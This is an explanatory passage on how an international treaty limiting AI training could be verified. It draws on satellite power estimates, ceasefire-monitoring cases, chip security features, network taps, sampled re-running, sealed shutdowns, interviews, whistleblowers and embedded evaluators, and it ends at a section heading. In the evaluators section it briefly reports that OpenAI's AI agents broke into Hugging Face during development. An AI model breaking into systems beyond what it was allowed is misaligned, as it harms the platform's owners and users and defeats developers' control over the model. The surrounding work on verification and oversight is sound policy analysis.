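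Once it has found a site, Epoch AI can estimate its electricity use from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. It identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. Then it calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computers and their network use. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

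One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those dimensions, Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit.

Other estimates are less exact. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Where Epoch AI could compare its predictions with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of it, but it had tuned the model using the same reference data, so this range may understate the error. Its broader analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate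 of 1,500 megawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. (This is a share of capacity, so it is not comparable with the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported as traced to a specific facility.) Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. The database shows that outsiders can find and measure many large data centres in a fairly open country when the builders are not trying to hide them. It is weaker evidence of what outsiders could find if a government withheld permits and disguised its buildings.

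### Looking for ten thousand chips

The prohibited run in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for about 29 days. To estimate the site's power, start with Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which puts that data centre at 237 megawatts of IT power for the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. That is about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, or 1.4 kilowatts with a PUE of 1.2. Ten thousand of them would draw

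10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14 MW.

The largest known AI sites approach 1,000 megawatts, about 70 times as much. At Omaha, each cooling-tower fan accounts for about 15 megawatts of cooling, so one such fan could remove nearly all the heat from the prohibited run. The fan would be 11 pixels wide in an image with 50-centimetre resolution. An analyst could see it easily, but many factories and large office buildings have cooling equipment too.

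Sources disagree about whether satellites would find a 14-megawatt site. It would exceed Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold of about 10 megawatts. But FAS limits its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack clear visual features. Epoch AI lists data centres below 100 megawatts as a gap in its coverage. Intelligence agencies may do better than either organisation because they have better images and more analysts. But the public record does not show that anyone can reliably find a site this small if its owner wants to hide it.

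A data centre is easiest to detect from above while it is being built. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A smaller site might take less time, but would probably still take many months, and satellites could photograph the cleared ground, walls, roofs and cooling units as they appeared. If the government converted an old factory that already had a strong grid connection, the only visible change might be some new equipment on the roof.

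An analyst who finds a large data centre may not be able to tell from above whether it is used for AI, because a bank or a video service could run an ordinary one of the same size, with the same generators, substation and fans. AI chips use more power per square metre of floor, so unusually heavy cooling for the size of the roof would be a reason for suspicion. It would not be proof, because the building might have several floors or spare cooling capacity.

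The chip count would also be uncertain. If Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 held for a site this small and the estimate were 14 megawatts, the true figure would fall between 10 and 20 megawatts four times out of five. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is roughly 7,000 to 14,000 chips. The conversion depends on the type of chip, which a photograph of the roof does not show. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the type from the owner's known chip purchases and the date the site opened. An inspector would have no such records for a secret project.

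Newer chips make the search harder still because they need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Omaha will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts of IT power. That is about 0.44 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, or 0.52 with the same PUE. The computing capacity in the example would then need only about 5 megawatts.

The run's 14 megawatts would be 1.4% of the power used by a legal 1,000-megawatt data centre, far less than the error in a satellite estimate. If the same chips had been doing permitted work before, the site's total power use might hardly change.

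### What heat can add

A thermal camera measures how warm the equipment is, which can help show whether a site is running. In *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the satellite company SatVu says that its thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, makes clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The camera that took the image later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 metres and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. These are a vendor's claims. At that resolution, one of Omaha's fans would be one or two pixels wide.

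Thermal images would be most useful if an agreement required a data centre to shut down, because warm cooling units would contradict a claim that the site was idle. They would be much less useful for identifying AI, because a Bitcoin mine is also full of hot chips, even though those chips cannot train a language model.

### The order and the computation

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI and computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data centre, their type or the power they use. FAS agrees that the images cannot show chips indoors but says they are useful for tracking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Epoch AI's results support FAS on the power of large sites, but Heim and Pilz are still largely right about the type of chip.

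Negotiators could therefore write some rules about things that a satellite can photograph. An agreement might freeze construction at named sites or ban new data centres above 100 megawatts. FAS compared company announcements with images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found inconsistencies, so imagery can already test an operator's claims about building work. A picture of new cooling units at a frozen site would be strong evidence of a violation, much like a picture of a tank in a buffer strip.

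The picture of the tank does not show whether a general ordered it forward or the crew took a wrong turn, so somebody still has to question the crew and their commander. Grand-Clément found that technology generally suits monitoring better than verification. A picture of a data centre does not even establish that a limit on training was violated. A satellite could photograph the building on each of the 29 days of the prohibited run, and the pictures would probably look the same if the chips had spent the month answering customers' questions. The pictures also may not show who is using the chips, since AI companies often rent computing power under secret contracts.

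## Cameras, drones and sensors placed on site

Inspectors would probably need devices inside a data centre to find out what its chips are doing. A camera or sensor on the ground can watch one place day and night, but someone has to install, power and repair it on territory that one of the parties controls. That party must therefore consent to it and will have many chances to interfere with it.

### Sensors in the Sinai passes

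In 1975 Israel agreed to withdraw from the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for tanks across the Sinai. Its defence minister, Shimon Peres, had complained that giving them up would cut Israel's warning of an attack from twelve hours to six. As a compromise, American civilians watched the passes using sensors. The UN had about 4,200 troops in the buffer zone but did not run the sensors.

According to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998), the US government owned the sensor system and hired a Texan company, E-Systems, to install and operate it under a few State Department officials. Congress barred serving soldiers and intelligence officers from operating it. The builders installed the four main sensor fields in four days and had the whole system running 28 days after construction began.

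Some sensors responded to vibration in the ground, and others to sound, magnetic disturbance, strain or heat. When one went off, operators checked the others and used optical and night-vision equipment to work out the cause. This happened an average of 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic or natural disturbances. In *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, Torgerson quotes an official who said the sensors picked up camels' footsteps.

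The mission's sensors were activated about 287,000 times over nearly four years. The mission reported 90 violations to a joint commission of all the parties, or roughly one for every 3,200 activations. It attributed 67 of them to Israel and two to Egypt. It could not identify the aircraft or people involved in the other 21, nearly a quarter of the total. All 90 were fairly minor, and the commission settled them easily.

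Egypt and Israel each had a surveillance station near the passes and could fly reconnaissance missions up to the middle of the buffer zone, without sharing the results, so neither had to rely on the Americans alone. The Americans inspected both stations. On their first visit they found several prohibited weapons at the Israeli station, which Israel removed before the Americans returned three days later.

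Day-to-day cooperation was often difficult. Vannoni writes that the mission's staff had to prove to both countries that everything they did or proposed was harmless. The system was also expensive, at $92.7 million to monitor 620 square kilometres. Political leaders in both countries eventually praised it, but by then they were making peace. The Sinai mission therefore provides little evidence of how the sensors would have performed against an army determined to get past them.

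### Six cameras in Nicosia

In early 2005 the UN cut its military force in Cyprus from 1,224 to 860 and reduced the number of permanently staffed observation posts from 17 to two. It decided to cover some of the gaps with cameras. Dorn (2013), in *Electronic Eyes on the Green Line*, estimates that one round-the-clock post cost about $170,000 a year, compared with $15,000 to buy and install a camera and $160 a year to maintain it.

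In February 2008 contractors installed six UN cameras along 1.5 kilometres of the buffer zone in central Nicosia, where the zone is three metres wide at its narrowest point. British soldiers watched the pictures in a UN operations centre. When they saw a violation, they telephoned the liaison officer of the army responsible. The UN had already invited local commanders from both sides to visit the centre separately and see what the cameras showed, and neither side objected.

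The UN used the pictures to settle arguments. Turkish forces had denied putting too many soldiers at one post, but stopped the practice after the UN showed them a recording. At another spot, the UN saw Greek Cypriot soldiers inside the buffer zone, some with rifles, and telephoned to complain. The soldiers left only when a UN officer arrived in person. In the cases Dorn describes, the UN took its evidence to the side that had broken the rules, which gave that side a chance to correct the problem before its opponent learned of it.

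The cameras were nearly useless in the dark without lighting, and the UN had lit the areas they covered at only four of the six sites. Foliage interrupted the radio link from one camera, and the UN could not trim a tree that formed part of the Turkish line. After lightning damaged another camera, the contractor took more than 100 days to repair it. Dorn thinks the two armies probably realised it was broken, because they stopped receiving complaints.

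Neither army in Nicosia would tolerate filming behind its own front line. Dorn also doubts that the armies would have accepted the cameras in the 1970s or 1980s, when they were still shooting at each other, and thinks they might have destroyed the cameras, as fighters later did with some of the OSCE's equipment in Ukraine. The cameras worked partly because the conflict had calmed down. Security and Human Rights Monitor names the Central African Republic as the only other place where the UN has used fixed cameras to watch hotspots.

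### Locked weapons in Nepal

A peace deal in 2006 ended a ten-year war between Nepal's government and Maoist rebels. The Maoist army moved into camps and put weapons into storage, and the national army stored the same number of similar weapons. The UN Mission in Nepal (UNMIN) monitored both stores from 2007. Dorn noted in his 2011 book, *Keeping watch*, that the parties themselves had asked for video monitoring.

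At the army's barracks in Kathmandu, UN teams attached barcodes to 2,855 weapons and stored them in 14 containers, according to UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*. The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration* (2007) reports that an army commander kept the key, while UN monitors stayed at the site 24 hours a day and used electronic surveillance. The same arrangements applied to the Maoists. IRIN (2006), a UN humanitarian news service, reported that the UN would supply a single lock for each container, give the key to the Maoist commander of the camp and watch a camera from its office there.

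Each side could therefore reach its weapons at any time, but not easily in secret. This probably made storage easier to accept, since neither army had to trust the UN or its former enemy with its ability to defend itself. In October 2009 the head of the mission told visiting diplomats that there had been few serious violations, according to UN News' *Diplomats from Security Council members tour barracks in Nepal* (2009).

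The arrangement covered only a few thousand weapons, a small part of a national army's arsenal, and a camera trained on a container could not show whether anyone had kept other weapons back. Some journalists believed that the UN was running the Maoist camps. UNMIN (2009) replied that it had no power to enforce the agreement or control the troops, and that Maoist commanders were responsible for security and access. The mission closed in January 2011 with the Maoist soldiers still waiting to join the national forces or return to civilian life. The parties agreed on follow-up monitoring only at the last minute. UN News' *Nepal* (2011) reports that the UN could then consider lending its cameras to the government and later donating them, which would have given control of the equipment to one of the two sides it had been watching.

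### Tampering, repairs and trust

Tamper evidence is any feature that shows afterwards that somebody opened, moved or disabled a device. It does not have to keep anyone out. In Nepal, anyone with a key or bolt cutters could have opened a container, but the UN would probably have seen it happen. The Sinai mission used several types of sensor so that one could confirm or correct another.

Monitors also need to notice when a device stops working. An officer in Nicosia who received no reports from a broken camera could have assumed the street was quiet. In a data centre, a 100-day outage would leave time to complete the 29-day training run from the earlier example three times. An AI agreement could require each device to send a signed signal every few minutes, and require the chips to stop if the signal was missing for more than, say, a day. Unlike the two armies in Cyprus, which lost nothing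 when a camera failed, the operator would then lose money during an outage and have good reason to repair the device quickly.

Trust also depends on who owns the device. In 2005 Greek Cypriot forces put up a camera at Ledra Street, in central Nicosia, and the Turkish side responded with one of its own. The UN complained, and both sides took their cameras down. Three years later they accepted a UN camera in the same place. The United States and China would have the same suspicion of sensors made by the other and installed in their own data centres. The two governments could build the devices together. Each could also take apart a random sample from every batch, and the inspectors would install the rest.

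Sharing the data would be harder. Vannoni's rule for cooperative monitoring gives every party equal access to whatever the sensors collect. Dorn (2004) likewise argues in *Blue Sensors* that sharing information with the parties builds confidence. A picture of a soldier in the wrong street is easy to share, but a complete record of the traffic inside a data centre could contain the operator's models and its customers' private data. Inspectors would have to share a conclusion instead, such as "this work matches the declaration", and both governments would have to trust how they reached it.

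### Software that looks for violations

A mission with many cameras needs people to watch them, and software could do part of that job. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026), a brief for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, examines South Korea's plans for the zone between it and North Korea. The zone is 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide and contains an estimated two million mines and unexploded munitions. South Korea's population is declining, which leaves fewer soldiers to patrol the zone. The country already has thousands of cameras there and has begun using AI to recognise what they show. It intends to add drones and ground robots, some of them armed, then move the operators to a base in the rear, and eventually let the machines work on their own unless a problem arises.

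Bosack served on the armistice commission of the UN Command, a US-led force that is separate from UN peacekeeping. He sees practical benefits in drones, which can fly over minefields and cover ground quickly. But North Korean soldiers sometimes do manual work in the demilitarized zone, and their axes can look like guns on a thermal camera. People also occasionally cross the zone to defect. If a monitoring system mistook either activity for an attack, the error could provoke a real attack.

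Even very accurate software would produce many false alarms. In the Sinai, sensors were activated about 3,200 times for every reported violation. A program that dismissed 99% of the harmless activations would still pass on about 32 false alarms for each reported violation. This would save operators a great deal of work, but somebody would still have to check the remaining cases.

New monitoring equipment can also create a legal problem. The Korean armistice of 1953 does not provide for uncrewed systems, and South Korea has not discussed its plans with the North. Bosack warns that a party may treat anything an agreement doesn't mention as a violation, and that one side's new equipment may lead the other to install more of its own. He recommends that the parties write into the agreement which systems they may use, where and for what purpose. He also recommends keeping a human in control of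 any system that can use force, and buying equipment designed for monitoring rather than combat. An AI agreement would need a similar list of permitted devices and a procedure for updating it, because the chips and the instruments that monitor them will change within a few years.

### Checking where a chip is

Negotiators could require AI chips to prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can therefore be no farther away than

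300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A chip moved 10,000 kilometres away would take at least 67 milliseconds to reply. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

Timing a chip's replies requires only ordinary network equipment. The difficulty is protecting the chip's secret key, because anyone who copied it could answer from another machine. Whether location checks are ready therefore depends on how well the chip protects the key. The checks could help inspectors keep the register of chips accurate, but they would not show what a chip was computing.

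### Security features inside the chip

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, starting with features built into the chips. Secure boot stops a chip from starting unless its software carries an approved signature. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it, even from the owner of the machine, and lets the chip issue a signed statement of what software it is running. Inspectors could approve software that logs the chip's activity, then analyse the logs later without seeing the operator's secrets.

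This method could give the clearest view of how a chip has been used. Some of the features it needs already exist to protect customers' data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing, which is available on recent Nvidia chips, can support credible claims about less sensitive work at a limited scale. It thinks verification would require serious investment in data centre security for extremely sensitive work.

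A government trying to hide a violation is also much harder to defend against than an ordinary hacker, because it can keep the chips for as long as it likes. It may not trust the companies that designed and made them. The working paper calls for a way to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design, and adds that operators might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

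### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data that chips exchange during a training run, so inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. Inspectors could add some versions to chips already in use, and both governments could examine a tap more easily than the inside of a chip. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips.

Researchers have yet to show that they can use a copy of all the data exchanged in a cluster to establish that the chips did the declared work and nothing else. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Such a rack typically holds a few dozen chips, while the training run in the example used ten thousand. Amodo builds such systems, so it has an interest in their success. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded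 team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more useful than a manufacturer's demonstration.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could keep a record of everything its chips computed and let inspectors rerun a small part of the computation. If the results match, that part of the record is probably accurate. The operator would have to hand over a digital fingerprint of the whole record before inspectors chose what to rerun, so that it couldn't alter the record afterwards.

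In the earlier example, a prohibited run to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used 32% of the chip-hours available over 90 days. Suppose the operator covered it up with false entries, and re-running any of those entries would always expose the cover-up. A random sample of *n* chip-hours would miss the run with probability 0.68<sup>*n*</sup>, so inspectors would need to sample six for a 90% chance of catching it. For the same chance of catching a run to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which used 3.2% of the chip-hours, they would need to sample 71 of the 21.6 million chip-hours in the period.

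The amount of computing is therefore not the main obstacle. One chip's work in a training run depends on data from thousands of others, so inspectors need a reliable record of those exchanges, which taps could supply. Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results because chips may add numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to allow for small differences without accepting a false record. An operator might also design code or data to pass the check while hiding other work, which the RAND paper lists as an unsolved problem.

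The record must also be complete for the compute accounting described earlier, so the paper's third layer adds physical measurements, such as the chips' electricity use, to estimate the total.

### A computer that both sides trust

Re-running a calculation requires the operator's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. The RAND paper therefore proposes small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. The operator would load the material, the cluster would repeat the calculation, and inspectors would learn only whether the result matched. Guards, cameras and sealed enclosures could protect the building much as they protected the containers in Nepal. Both governments would need assurance that nobody could take data out afterwards. Amodo is working on ways to wipe a machine's memory, and researchers in the wider field are studying how to prove the data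 is gone.

These facilities would be much smaller than the data centres they served. But engineers would first have to build one that both American and Chinese officials considered safe for their own companies' models, which the paper lists as work still to do.

### How ready the methods are

The RAND paper dates from July 2025 and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. The table lists the paper's six layers, along with the pilots that companies described in 2026.

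| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip has done | Some features are in use; versions that could resist a hostile government need more research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | Small pilots; methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Physical sensors and re-running of work | Whether declared work is genuine and adds up to the total | Small pilots; tests against faked records are unfinished |
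| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to set up; effectiveness is uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Long practised elsewhere; effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Evidence of any part of a secret project | In use already; hard for others to check |

Only the first three layers would let inspectors verify a workload directly, and none of them is ready to deploy against a government that wants to cheat. The field is still small. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. By May 2026, a broader meeting on evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that government and industry build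 a fully verifiable data centre, so presumably none exists yet.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspections of whole laboratories already make an international slowdown technically possible and that only political will is missing. That may be true of a slowdown policed mainly by people. But with the devices available today, inspectors could not confirm that ten thousand running chips were doing only permitted work. If the United States and China agreed on a pause now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to check that the centres stayed shut.

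### Locked rifles and idle chips

A shutdown might follow the model of Nepal's containers. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre against the register, disconnect the power, seal the racks and install cameras, and some inspectors would stay on site. The operator could keep the keys, since the aim would be to detect any restart. A power meter would provide a further check, because the ten thousand chips in the example would draw about 14 megawatts if they were running.

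This arrangement avoids the hardest problem in workload verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person standing beside a working computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors need no such tools to see whether a container is locked or a rack has no power, and they can check either one without seeing a company's models or an army's plans.

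A shutdown might also give more warning than a locked container. A soldier who broke the lock in Nepal would have had a working rifle at once, whereas the ten thousand chips in the example would need about three days after a restart to reach even 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. However, a 1,000-megawatt site has room for about 70 times as many chips. They wouldn't work together perfectly, but if they did, they could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about an hour and 10<sup>25</sup> in ten. At the largest sites, inspectors might therefore have to remove or disable parts that take weeks to replace.

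Nepal's rule that both sides lock up equal numbers of weapons would be difficult to copy for AI chips. If the United States and China locked up the same number of chips, the country with more would keep the same numerical advantage. They could instead agree to shut every site above a certain size, but the country with more large sites would give up more.

Idle chips would also cost their owners far more than stored rifles cost an army. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, shutting down ten thousand chips for 90 days would cost about $43 million in lost income, and hospitals, businesses and other customers would lose the services that ran on them. Without workload verification, inspectors could not safely let permitted work continue. The pressure to reopen would grow every month, so governments that want a long pause have a strong reason to pay for better devices first.

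Like the compute limits discussed earlier, a shutdown would neither reveal hidden chips nor withdraw existing models. A rifle in a locked container is out of use, but a developer whose data centre had shut down could still run its finished models on any chips outside the agreement.

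## Monitoring teams and inspectors

An inspector who finds a broken seal on a rack of chips knows that someone opened the rack, but still has to find out who and why. Ceasefire observers spend much of their time on similar questions, and to answer them they usually have to visit the site and talk to people who disagree about what happened.

### Five rebels on three motorcycles

On 16 January 2017, security forces near El Capricho, in the Colombian department of Guaviare, detained five armed people in civilian clothes on three motorcycles. The five belonged to the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a rebel movement that had signed a peace agreement with the government two months earlier and was gathering its members in camps. Observers from the UN, the government and the FARC had to decide together whether anyone had broken the ceasefire.

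Such a case usually starts with a complaint. The team checks whether the ceasefire covers the matter and contacts commanders on both sides, so that nobody tries to free the prisoners by force. The team then travels to the site, records where the arrest took place and examines the weapons. It interviews the soldiers and the rebels separately, because each group has reasons to leave things out, and compares their accounts with those of their commanders.

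The UN Mission in Colombia's *Report of the Tripartite Monitoring and Verification Mechanism* (2017) records that a commander had ordered five people who lived at a FARC camp in San Miguel to go to Puerto Nuevo. The observers concluded that the FARC had committed a slight violation and sent both parties recommendations for avoiding further incidents.

A drone could have filmed the motorcycles, but it could not have recorded an order given earlier at a camp. Without evidence of the order, the FARC could have blamed five undisciplined members.

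The finding came out 18 days after the arrests. That was quick enough for a slight violation in Colombia, but the prohibited training run in the earlier example takes 29 days. Inspectors working at this speed would publish when the run was about 60% complete, even if someone complained on its first day.

### What instruments leave to people

Grand-Clément concludes that technology cannot replace people in ceasefire monitoring, especially in analysing data, talking to the parties and calming them down. Most of the devices she studied also work better for large movements in the open than for small or private ones. Her judgement is well informed, since she interviewed 46 people and reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements, but nobody has tested it by comparing missions with and without observers.

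Bosack gives the example of North Korean soldiers whose axes can look like guns. A better camera might help, but if the other side answers the telephone, an officer who can call and ask what the soldiers are doing may settle the matter sooner.

### Colombia's three-way mechanism

By September 2017 the UN mission had 428 international observers from 19 countries, close to its ceiling of 450. It also had 96 international and 78 Colombian civilian staff, 53 UN volunteers, and offices at nine regional and 26 local sites. The UN coordinated the three-way mechanism, in which its observers worked alongside those of the government and the FARC.

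In its final report on the mission, the United Nations (2017) counted 491 requests to verify incidents. The mechanism verified 473 of them and found that 331, or 70%, were outside its mandate. The other 142 were 78 breaches that came from misunderstandings or poor coordination, 54 minor violations and 10 serious violations.

Over half of the genuine breaches therefore needed explaining more than punishing. AI inspectors should expect similar breaches, because operators will miscount chips and miss deadlines for updating the register.

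The joint teams were willing to find fault with their own sides. In the bulletin that covered El Capricho, they found against the FARC three times and the government twice. In one case, soldiers had driven a truck into a FARC camp. In another, the FARC had attacked a man who had left the movement and killed the woman with him. The bulletin listed one contact each from the UN, the government and the FARC. A FARC member who doubted the findings could ask one of his own side's observers about them, which is probably the main advantage of a joint team.

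The United Nations called the mechanism "an invaluable confidence-building tool" and partly credited it for how well the ceasefire held, though the UN was judging its own work and acknowledged that both parties also had a firm political will to make peace. The parties' behaviour is better evidence. The mechanism recorded no serious violations in its last three months, and both parties asked the UN to stay and verify other parts of the agreement.

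The FARC also gave up its weapons. Its members in the mechanism went first, handing over 140 guns in March 2017, according to the UN Mission in Colombia's *UN mission receives 140 weapons from FARC-EP members in the tripartite Mechanism* (2017). In total, the mission collected 8,994 arms, almost 1.8 million rounds of ammunition and 38 tonnes of explosives.

Some of this came from hidden caches. The FARC told the mission about more than 1,000 of them, and the UN cleared 750 before its deadline in September. The Colombian army then took charge of the rest, with help from former rebels. The UN could check the caches it was told about, but the total depended on what the FARC chose to disclose, much as a register of chips would depend on what their owners declared.

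Despite the trust between the parties, former rebels remained in danger. From January 2017 the mission received reports that 13 former FARC members and 12 relatives had been killed. Investigators had not yet established the motive in most cases, but the main threats seemed to come from other armed groups and FARC dissidents, which were not represented in the mechanism.

### A visit to a data centre

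An inspector at a data centre would start with fairly simple tasks, comparing the building with its declaration, checking the seals and monitoring devices, and counting the chips. If 500 of the 10,000 registered chips were missing, a random sample of 45 places in the racks would have a 90% chance of including at least one gap. A small team could probably check that many in a day or two. But chips sit inside servers, so engineers might have to switch some machines off and open them. Reading the serial numbers from a screen would be faster, but the operator controls the software that displays them.

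Observers in Colombia learned some of their technical work on the job. The mission sent videos showing its local teams how to destroy ammunition and unstable explosives safely. An AI body could similarly train people to check serial numbers and seals, and reserve its few specialists for examining records of what AI chips had computed.

### Questioning staff

Interviews with engineers can help an inspector interpret records correctly, and may reveal contradictions between their accounts. An engineer hiding a month spent on a prohibited run has to invent other work that matches the project files and colleagues' accounts. An inspector who interviews ten engineers separately has a fair chance of finding a mistake in the cover story, unless the government has rehearsed it well.

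Outsiders already use interviews to assess AI companies. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a risk report by the developer Anthropic. METR's non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had asked for that review. Staff on a secret project would have far more to hide, and a security officer might sit next to them, so an agreement would have to guarantee private interviews and let inspectors choose whom to see.

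### Whistleblowers

The number of people who know about a project affects the chance that one of them reports it. Suppose that 200 people know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of telling the inspectors. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%.

The chance that at least one person talks falls to 18% if the government uses only 20 people, or if it keeps all 200 but chooses people who are ten times less likely to talk. These percentages are invented, but they show why a government would spend so much effort on selecting its staff.

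Some AI employees do speak out. According to the Institute for Progress, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and publicly accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Several of his colleagues supported him. But these employees were giving opinions about publicly known companies, whereas an engineer who revealed a classified project in the United States or China could go to prison.

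Negotiators could ask both governments to exempt reports to the inspectors from their secrecy laws, though intelligence officials would surely object. Inspectors would also have to avoid exposing their sources. If they went straight to a building the day after an engineer described it, the government would know that someone had talked. They could disguise the reason for the visit by going to several other sites in the same week, but this would take more time and staff.

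A whistleblower's report is only a lead. The person may have misunderstood what the chips were doing or want revenge on an employer, and a rival government could send false reports to provoke an intrusive search. If AI inspectors received the same share of irrelevant complaints as the observers in Colombia did, they would set aside seven out of ten.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every leading AI developer permanently host a team of outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

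Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason for inspectors to be present early in a model's development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator, but the point also applies to an AI agreement, because an inspector who sees only finished models learns about a prohibited training run after it has ended.

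Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed the call to slow down, but that did not commit xAI to letting evaluators in.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that a METR team had started work at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe some of the terms, which are narrower than Anthropic's.

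| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; records of flagged behaviour |
| Known limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Scope set for each assessment; restrictions on talking to staff |
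| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |

The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for whistleblowers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something to report would therefore have to reveal it to the company first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds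 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

Both arrangements are company pledges, and neither gives any government or international body a right to inspect. The companies are American, and they chose their evaluators and decided what to show them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. A US law could make the access compulsory, but it would not by itself let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories or American inspectors into Chinese ones.

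A treaty inspector might also need something that METR's team cannot routinely see. A common approximation for the size of a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the model uses every parameter for every token. Some architectures use only a tenth of the parameters for each token, which would reduce the total to 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, just below MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. An inspector who knew the model's size and training data but not its architecture would have to use the chips' records to work out whether the run exceeded the limit.

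### Finding enough inspectors

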